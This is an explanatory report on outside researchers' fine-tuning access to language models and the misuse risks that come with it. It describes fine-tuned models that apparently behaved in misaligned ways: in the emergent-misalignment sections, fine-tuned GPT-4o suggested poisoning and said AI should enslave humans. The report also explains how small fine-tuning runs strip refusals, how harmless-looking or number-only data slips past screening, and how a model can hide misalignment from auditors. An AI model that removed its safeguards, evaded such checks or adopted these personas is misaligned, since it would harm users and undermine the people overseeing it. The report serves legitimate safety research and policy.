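# Fine-tuning access and open evaluation tools for outside AI safety research, and their misuse risks

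## What fine-tuning access and evaluation tools are

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further, on a smaller set of examples or rewards, to change how it behaves. People outside the company that built a model can do this in two ways. In hosted fine-tuning, they send data through a programming interface to a provider, which trains the model on its own computers and keeps it. If the company has published the model for download, outsiders can train it themselves on any computers they can get. An evaluation framework is software that runs a set of tests on a model and scores the answers. Outside safety researchers need fine-tuning to change a model and evaluation to measure the effect. Other people can use the same fine-tuning access to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

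### Pretraining and safety training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). To produce an answer, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's probabilities with the token that came next in some existing text, then shifting each weight slightly in whichever direction would have made that token more likely.

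In pretraining, developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Outside researchers therefore nearly always start from a model someone else has pretrained.

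Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but does not reliably refuse any kind of request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of two small models and to the chat versions their developers had trained from them. Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in its base version and 0% in its chat version. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

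Most of that gap comes from safety training, in which the developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. After pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, or reward the answers that people prefer. Both methods adjust the weights that pretraining set, and no part of the model protects the refusals from later training. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can therefore change its refusals, and may do so unintentionally. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this "safety alignment drift" and point out that a model may start to answer harmful requests or start to refuse harmless ones. Because the weights can still be changed, outsiders can also use fine-tuning to try to make a model safer, which is called safety tuning.

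Companies also put protections around a model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, and checks on who holds an account. "Safeguard" covers both these external measures and the ones trained into the model. Someone who obtains the model's weights gets only the trained safeguards with them.

### Examples and rewards

The simpler kind of fine-tuning works from examples. The user supplies pairs of a request *x* and a desired answer *y*, and training makes each token of that answer more likely, given the request and the tokens before it. In symbols, it reduces the loss

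−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Someone has to write or generate the answers first, and the model learns to imitate them.

In fine-tuning on rewards, or reinforcement learning, the user supplies requests and a way to score the model's answers, but no example answers. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right. In a common version, the model answers each request several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If four answers to a problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

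A reward gives a model far less information than a written answer does. Thinking Machines estimates that a reward provides roughly one bit per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length, while a written answer provides information at every token. For attempts thousands of tokens long, this means rewards provide about a thousand times less information per token. If no attempt ever earns a reward, the model has nothing to learn from. Rewards are therefore better suited to eliciting and improving what a model can already sometimes do.

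### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model, and the computer must hold several extra numbers in memory for each one. Most users lack the hardware to do this for large models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Much hosted fine-tuning is now based on this method.

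Most of a model's weights sit in large square or rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the rule as

W′ = W + BA.

If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r, the rank, is small. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added, but training changes only B and A. In practice, a fixed constant also multiplies BA. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

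For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, LoRA instead trains A and B, which have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 in total. That is one number for every 128 that full fine-tuning trains.

The saving is mostly in memory and storage. The amount of arithmetic falls much less, because the computer still has to run the whole original model. Thinking Machines calculates that each pass takes slightly more than two thirds as much arithmetic as in full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions sharing one copy of the original model took up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

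A provider can therefore serve many customers from one copy of the original model, with a small B and A for each. Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted service for open-weight models, uses LoRA to run several training jobs at once on shared hardware, which the company says should help reduce costs, according to The Decoder. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA applied to all of a model's layers matched full fine-tuning when training on rewards or on small to medium sets of examples. It fell behind when the examples held more information than B and A could store and, in some settings, when the computer processed many examples at each training step. Changing how a model answers, including when it refuses, usually takes little data.

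### Levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven degrees of openness, from models that outsiders cannot access to models published with all their data and code. Three of them matter most for misuse and outside research.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider can see | What the provider can block or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The request; the weights stay as they are | Requests and answers | Single answers, accounts, the whole service |
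| Hosted fine-tuning | The behaviour of a private version, through the data or rewards supplied | Training data, the resulting model, later requests and answers | Training jobs, finished versions, accounts, the whole service |
| Published weights | Everything, including any filter around the model | Nothing that happens on the user's own computers | Future downloads from its own site; no copy already taken |

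Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the term black-box access for being able only to query a model. They consider it unreliable for finding hidden weaknesses because no evaluator can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They class the ability to fine-tune a model on one's own data as grey-box access. It gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do, and they consider it especially valuable when ordinary users will also be able to modify the model. White-box access adds a full view of the model's internal workings and free choice of the training objective. Anyone with a model's published weights has all of this access.

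A provider that hosts fine-tuning can screen the data before training, test the model afterwards and monitor how the customer uses it. These checks may not catch a determined customer, but the provider can always end access, as OpenAI began to do in May 2026 when it closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it. Developers can't reliably withdraw weights once they are published. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere, and developers cannot make anyone install a corrected version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, a 2026 proposal for matching access to risk, draws on earlier experiments to compare the two forms of access. Users have removed safety training through hosted fine-tuning as well, but the proposal describes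 removal as far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

Two ideas follow from this. One is staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, for example from queries to hosted fine-tuning to published weights, and checks for problems at each step. The other is tamper resistance, which is how well a model's built-in safeguards survive later changes to its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names tamper resistance as a key goal for open-weight models. It also says that a worst-case assessment of such a model must include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, because testing the model as released would miss that harm.

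### Evaluation frameworks and what they measure

An evaluation has three parts. The test set is a list of requests, usually with a note of what a correct or acceptable answer should contain. The procedure determines how the model handles each request, which may involve answering a single question or using tools inside an isolated computer to complete a long task. The scorer grades each result. In *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, these parts are called the dataset, solver and scorer. Keeping them separate lets a researcher run one test on many models, or replace a poor scorer without changing the rest.

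The scorer deserves the most suspicion. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This count cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish, so they added a second score from a model trained to recognise harmful content. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Model judges assess meaning, but they also make mistakes. Rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies used nearly the same test set, procedure and scorer.

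Researchers who study refusals often use two rates. The harmful-compliance rate, which Qi and colleagues call the harmfulness rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 33 of 330 harmful requests has a rate of 10%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of 0%, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. Anyone who reports an improvement in one rate should therefore report the other.

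Neither rate measures how much damage a harmful answer could do. A low harmful-compliance rate may mean that the model knows how to help but refuses, or that it doesn't know how. To find out which, developers make and test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. If that version still fails at a dangerous task, it probably lacks the ability. A helpful-only model is itself hazardous. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses one for help with a cyberattack.

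### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training changes less of a model than its effects suggest. Qi and colleagues found that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins. In their tests, a very short fine-tuning run affected those tokens most and raised the rate at which one model complied with harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9%. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity (roughly, one pattern among thousands). They also found that a small change to the weights could nearly eliminate refusals while leaving other abilities almost intact.

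Later work qualifies both findings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, though steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. On depth, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer. Shallow safety training is therefore a product of current methods, and better ones may reach deeper. This result does not settle whether the added depth would survive fine-tuning meant to remove it.

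### Dual use and marginal risk

Fine-tuning access and evaluation tools are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful purposes. A researcher has to retrain a model to learn whether a safeguard survives retraining, and someone else can use the same process to remove the safeguard. Attackers can also use the tests that developers run to find where refusals fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists easier safety research among the benefits of open-weight models, and forms of misuse that nobody can monitor among their risks.

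People usually judge such a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. By that measure, publishing a model no more capable than others already available for download adds little risk, even if its safeguards are easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can estimate the added harm with much precision in advance, and that a series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each is acceptable compared with the one before. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and to act as their capabilities grew.

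## How ten training examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Two months later Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of the model's refusals and cost less than $0.20. The paper was the first widely cited evidence that a customer could undo safety training through a company's own service. Qi later helped explain the result by showing that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

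Both models in the study are long out of date, and OpenAI has since added checks to its fine-tuning service and begun to close it. The study's other main finding is less dated: ordinary, harmless training data also weakened refusals, so customers could lose a model's safety training without meaning to.

### Two models and three kinds of data

The team tested one model of each access type. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on OpenAI's computers, and the team controlled little besides the data it sent. Llama-2-7B-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta. The team ran the fine-tuning itself and updated every weight.

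The team fine-tuned each model on three kinds of data in separate experiments. The openly harmful data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The team wrote the seemingly neutral data to weaken refusals without including anything harmful. The ordinary data came from public collections that developers use to make models more helpful.

The team tested the models on 330 harmful requests it had written, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. None of the openly harmful training examples appeared in the test, so a model could not score highly by repeating memorised answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. The team gave each original model the same standing instructions as its fine-tuned version. The starting rates in the table differ because those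 instructions differed between datasets.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful, 10 examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful, 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Seemingly neutral, 10 examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary, two text collections | 5.5% → 31.8% and 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.3% → 16.1% and 0.6% → 12.1% |
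| Ordinary, questions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning removed the models' refusals, so they used harmful knowledge they already had from pretraining. Ten examples are too few to teach a model 11 kinds of harmful knowledge. The models also kept their ability to do harmless tasks.

OpenAI screened customers' training data in 2023, but this did not stop any of these experiments. Better screening was possible at the time. When the team gave GPT-4 the 100 openly harmful examples, it rated all of them 5, the highest harmfulness score. But neither GPT-4 nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the seemingly neutral examples. The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them and withheld the most harmful material.

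### Losing safety by accident

After fine-tuning on ordinary data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to nearly one request in three, up from about one in 18. The increase was much smaller than with data designed to make the model harmful, but it appeared in all five combinations of model and dataset that the team tried. In both models, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weakest. The team suspected that the developers' safety training had covered some categories better than others. Departing from the recommended training settings generally made the loss of safety worse.

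Accidental loss of refusals needs different remedies from misuse. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren may assume that the original refusals are still there and never test them, whereas someone who removes refusals on purpose knows what the resulting model will do. Screening the company's training data for harmful content doesn't help, because the data contains none. But the company has good reason to accept a fix that restores the refusals, while a malicious user would reject or undo it.

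The team tested one such repair on GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 openly harmful ones lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the ten seemingly neutral examples lowered it from 87.3% to 13.0%. The repair helped least with ordinary data, where 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8% and 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. The best result, 19.7% with 500 examples, reversed less than half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

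The model did not return to its original rate in any case. The team found this unsurprising, because OpenAI had trained the original model on human preferences as well as examples, while the remedy used only examples. The team did not study how the remedy affected the model's usefulness. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can add safety examples to every customer's data, even if the customer doesn't want them. Meta could not do this for a model that people had already downloaded.

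### How close hosted fine-tuning comes to open weights

In 2023 legislators were debating whether to treat open-weight models as a special danger. Qi and colleagues argued that hosted fine-tuning brings the risk of a closed model, whose weights the company keeps, closer to that of an open one. The same seven authors put it more strongly in a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They called closed models with hosted fine-tuning "much closer to open-access models in risk profile", and wrote elsewhere in the brief that customisation results in "the same risks". They reasoned that safeguards had proved equally cheap and easy to remove from both, and that no known remedy could reliably prevent their removal.

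They therefore advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models than on whether the weights are public. They wanted providers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and governments to encourage companies to share their safety mechanisms so that customers could restore them afterwards. They also asked for guidelines and legal protection for researchers who attack models to find weaknesses. The 2023 study had also pointed out that it was unclear under US law whether anyone would be liable if a customer's fine-tuning removed the developer's safeguards and someone was harmed.

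The argument holds for safeguards trained into the weights, but it is weaker for the controls that only a host has: screening training data, testing the fine-tuned model, monitoring use and ending access.

Data inspection missed the seemingly neutral examples in 2023, and according to *DataShield* (2026), standard content filters still miss the harmless-looking examples that weaken safety most. It also requires searching customers' private data, a drawback that Henderson and colleagues acknowledged. Testing the finished model can fail too. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on the standard test but 63.3% under a condition that an auditor would not know to try.

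Monitoring how customers use a hosted model is harder to evade, because their harmful requests and the model's answers all pass through the provider's computers. A filter can still catch harmful answers after the model has lost its refusals, although a determined customer may also train the model to disguise them.

A Canadian government experiment gives some idea of how much a provider's controls can matter. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same ordinary data. Afterwards, both open-weight models answered substantially more harmful requests, while GPT-4o-mini, trained through OpenAI's service, answered fewer. OpenAI's training log listed a safety evaluation, but the researchers could not tell which measure had produced the result. Nobody was trying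 to evade OpenAI's checks, so the experiment is evidence about accidental loss of refusals, not determined misuse.

Partway through testing, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for political persuasion. The researchers dropped those questions from the remaining tests. A provider's abuse monitoring can therefore also hinder outside safety research.

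The brief was right that a trained safeguard offers little protection once customers can fine-tune, but it went too far in calling the risks the same. The difference depends on how much the provider uses its control. It was small in practice in 2023, when OpenAI's checks stopped none of the experiments.

### Accidental loss in newer models

Ordinary fine-tuning still weakens refusals in the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights were fine-tuned into 138 versions using only harmless data. In 84 of those versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

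The kind of data made a large difference. When Cao and colleagues trained versions of seven models with LoRA, general instructions and coding requests weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases. Maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42, all versions of one model trained on maths. However, a customer cannot rely on this pattern. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the same collection of maths problems that had left its refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' tests. The type of fine-tuning may also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training on automatically checked rewards, instead of example answers, preserves safeguards.

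Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated a training run, changing only the random starting point, harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points. Fraser and colleagues had seen the same on a smaller scale, with one model scoring from 73% to 82% on their test. A single measurement of a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, or that one remedy works better than another.

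The 2023 study had suggested that a model might accidentally lose its refusals because fine-tuning erased some of its safety training, or because training it to be more helpful worked against refusing. Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which they fitted to each original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The models evidently still represent a request as harmful, but this affects the start of their answers less. A probe cannot prove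 cause, and this one was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources.

In a causal test, Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary examples, then replaced its last-layer activity with the original model's. This restored 96.9% of the original model's preference for starting with a refusal.

If the knowledge is still there, repair should take few examples, and Guo and colleagues found that it did. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised the standard Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Versions with extra safety training suffered similar losses, but further training on ten safety examples brought their rate down to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. These results are much better than those of 2023, perhaps because the safety examples came after the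 ordinary data instead of being mixed into it, though the models differed too. Scores on general knowledge tests mostly held up.

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also helped at first. After 100 examples the standard model's rate was 2.4%, lower than before training, but after 5,000 it had reached 44.8%. Hosted services that use LoRA therefore incidentally provide some protection when customers train on small datasets, but much less when the datasets are large. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the figures may not carry over to much larger ones.

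Results for publicly released models are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found that one family had become safer and three less safe. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found that eight public relatives of Meta's small chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. The worst of the eight was Meta's own base model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss is about 3 points. A smaller group of Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no average loss. These losses are far smaller than those in the laboratory, but Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so nobody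 yet knows how common accidental safety loss is among the many thousands of fine-tuned models online.

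## How outside researchers found emergent misalignment

The experiments of 2023 tested whether fine-tuning makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), a group outside OpenAI, used the company's commercial service to train GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, to write insecure computer code. The model began to give hostile or dangerous answers even to harmless questions on other subjects. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, gave the effect its name. A model is misaligned when it acts against the values and goals its developers meant it to have. "Emergent" here means that the behaviour went well beyond anything in the training examples.

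The discovery of emergent misalignment is the strongest case that hosted fine-tuning benefits safety. Outside researchers found an unexpected weakness in a leading commercial model, and four months later OpenAI researchers published a study of its cause.

### An accidental discovery

The group, centred on the nonprofit Truthful AI in Berkeley, had been studying how much language models can report about themselves. In an earlier experiment, it had trained models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The models described their decisions as bold, though the examples contained no words like "risk". The group then trained models on insecure code, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

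The researchers assembled 6,000 examples, each pairing an ordinary programming request with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples marked the code as insecure. After training GPT-4o on them, the researchers asked it to rate itself, and it gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 for alignment. The alignment score led them to investigate further. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but it responded to harmless questions by recommending expired medication to someone who was bored, suggesting poisoning a husband, and writing that AI should enslave humans.

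The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team fixed the 48 questions in advance but chose the eight afterwards, because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore fairer. Two other OpenAI models were less affected. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for code.

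### Ruling out simpler explanations

To check whether fine-tuning on any code could have caused the change, the team trained models on secure answers to the same programming requests. These models did not become broadly misaligned.

The flawed code itself was another possible cause, since a model might associate it with hackers and crime. To test this, the team built a teaching version of the data, in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that the answers were identical to the original ones and only the requests differed. Models trained on the teaching version also stayed aligned in the team's tests, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. It seems to have mattered that the assistant gave flawed code, without warning, to people who had not asked for it.

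Giordani found evidence of this difference inside an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, by calculating how each example would change some of its weights. Examples from the same dataset tended to push the weights in similar directions, while an ordinary example and a teaching example often pushed them in unrelated or opposite directions, even though their answers came from the same set.

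The third possibility, familiar from 2023, was that the model had simply lost its refusals. The team compared its models with "jailbroken" ones, which it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as what it wished for, much more often than the jailbroken one. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, later tried a standard test of harmful requests on models with emergent misalignment and saw no strong effect. A customer who checks only whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

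One of these controls, the teaching version, has since proved weaker than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by several of the original researchers, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 on it. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the teaching requests. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%, so the control still holds for the model used in the original claim.

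### What the service allowed and what it hid

OpenAI's service let a small nonprofit alter one of the most capable models of the day without owning the hardware to run it. Access was also cheap. Al-Sibai's *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster* describes a separate GPT-4o experiment by the AI firm AE Studio, which paid $10 for access to OpenAI's developer platform. After training on a few examples of flawed code, the model produced calls for violence against Jewish people and fantasies about America's downfall.

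The service did not let outsiders look at the model's internal activity. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the team did not think it had a full explanation.

The service also withheld the intermediate versions of a model that training produces. Schreiber and Goldstein saved such versions while training open-weight models on insecure code and found that misalignment tended to appear late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. They could not try this on GPT-4o, so they made each training step smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

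### Persona features inside GPT-4o

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, who had the model's weights and could study its internals, reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and showed that it did not depend on code. They trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. All became broadly misaligned, while versions trained on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker could use a fine-tuning service to corrupt a model with data that is merely incorrect, which might pass checks for malicious content.

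To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned versions. They then strengthened these features in the original GPT-4o, weakened them in the misaligned versions, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

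The most influential of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity also separated every misaligned version in the main experiments from every aligned one. This activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still passed the misalignment test, so it might serve as an early warning.

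Wang and colleagues think a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so training strengthens that imitation, and the model also takes on the character's other traits.

A small amount of further training reversed the effect. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, 2% of the number that had caused the problem, lowered its misalignment score to 0%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not quite returned to their original level, and the team did not claim that light retraining would cure other kinds of misalignment.

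Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, so older behaviour resurfaces. The misaligned and base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the chat version gave it a low probability. But OpenAI also tested a helpful-only GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse, and training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary model became. Lost refusals cannot explain that result, though a broader loss of good behaviour might. OpenAI's later follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that restoring their activity can re-align the model. Both accounts may be partly right.

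### Replications and disputes in 2026

Researchers have reproduced the basic effect in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment in GPT-4o rose by 13.4 percentage points on 240 new test prompts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion weights.

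It is less clear how easily the effect can be reversed. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and a second round of harmful advice had no effect. Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, much smaller than GPT-4o, so the study doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it makes 120 examples a poor guide to how much repair another model would need.

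A repair may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions came in a format resembling the original code data, the rate was about ten times as high, though still just 0.41%. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data from the start hid much more misalignment. Models trained this way gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate reached 25.0% in the code-like format.

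As with refusals, misalignment rates depend on the scorer. Rao and colleagues used a common rule that counts an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that lost ability can be mistaken for bad intent when misalignment is measured as a single rate, and that models with similar rates can differ markedly in what they do wrong. It proposes measuring eight behaviours separately, each against a model trained on matching harmless data.

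### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), which also relied on the same service, reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on what remains, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably when they trained GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Cloud and colleagues also showed that misalignment can spread from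 model to model in this way.

The result is a problem for any provider that screens training data, because a reader would find nothing to object to in a list of numbers. Filters also missed some harmless-looking examples in the 2023 experiments, but those contained text that a better filter might have flagged.

The reliability of subliminal learning is less clear. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Cloud and colleagues found the effect for only four animals. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more, but only under narrow conditions. With LoRA at rank 8, the share of answers naming a cat rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. At rank 128 the share was only 1.4%, and with full fine-tuning the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on giving the student the same standing instructions as in training. The student showed a preference for wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions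 and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on a trait.

That conclusion may not extend to the OpenAI models, where the effect was strongest. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the service as updating all the weights. If that is right, LoRA cannot be the cause in those models.

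### Whether open-weight models would have been enough

The case for commercial access is weaker if outsiders could have found emergent misalignment in open-weight models, and the original team's results suggest that they could have. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the team fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the same 6,000 examples. According to Giordani, the effect was most pronounced in that model and GPT-4o.

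Open weights have also been better for finding out why emergent misalignment happens, because they let researchers examine and change a model's internal features, which OpenAI's customers could not do with GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

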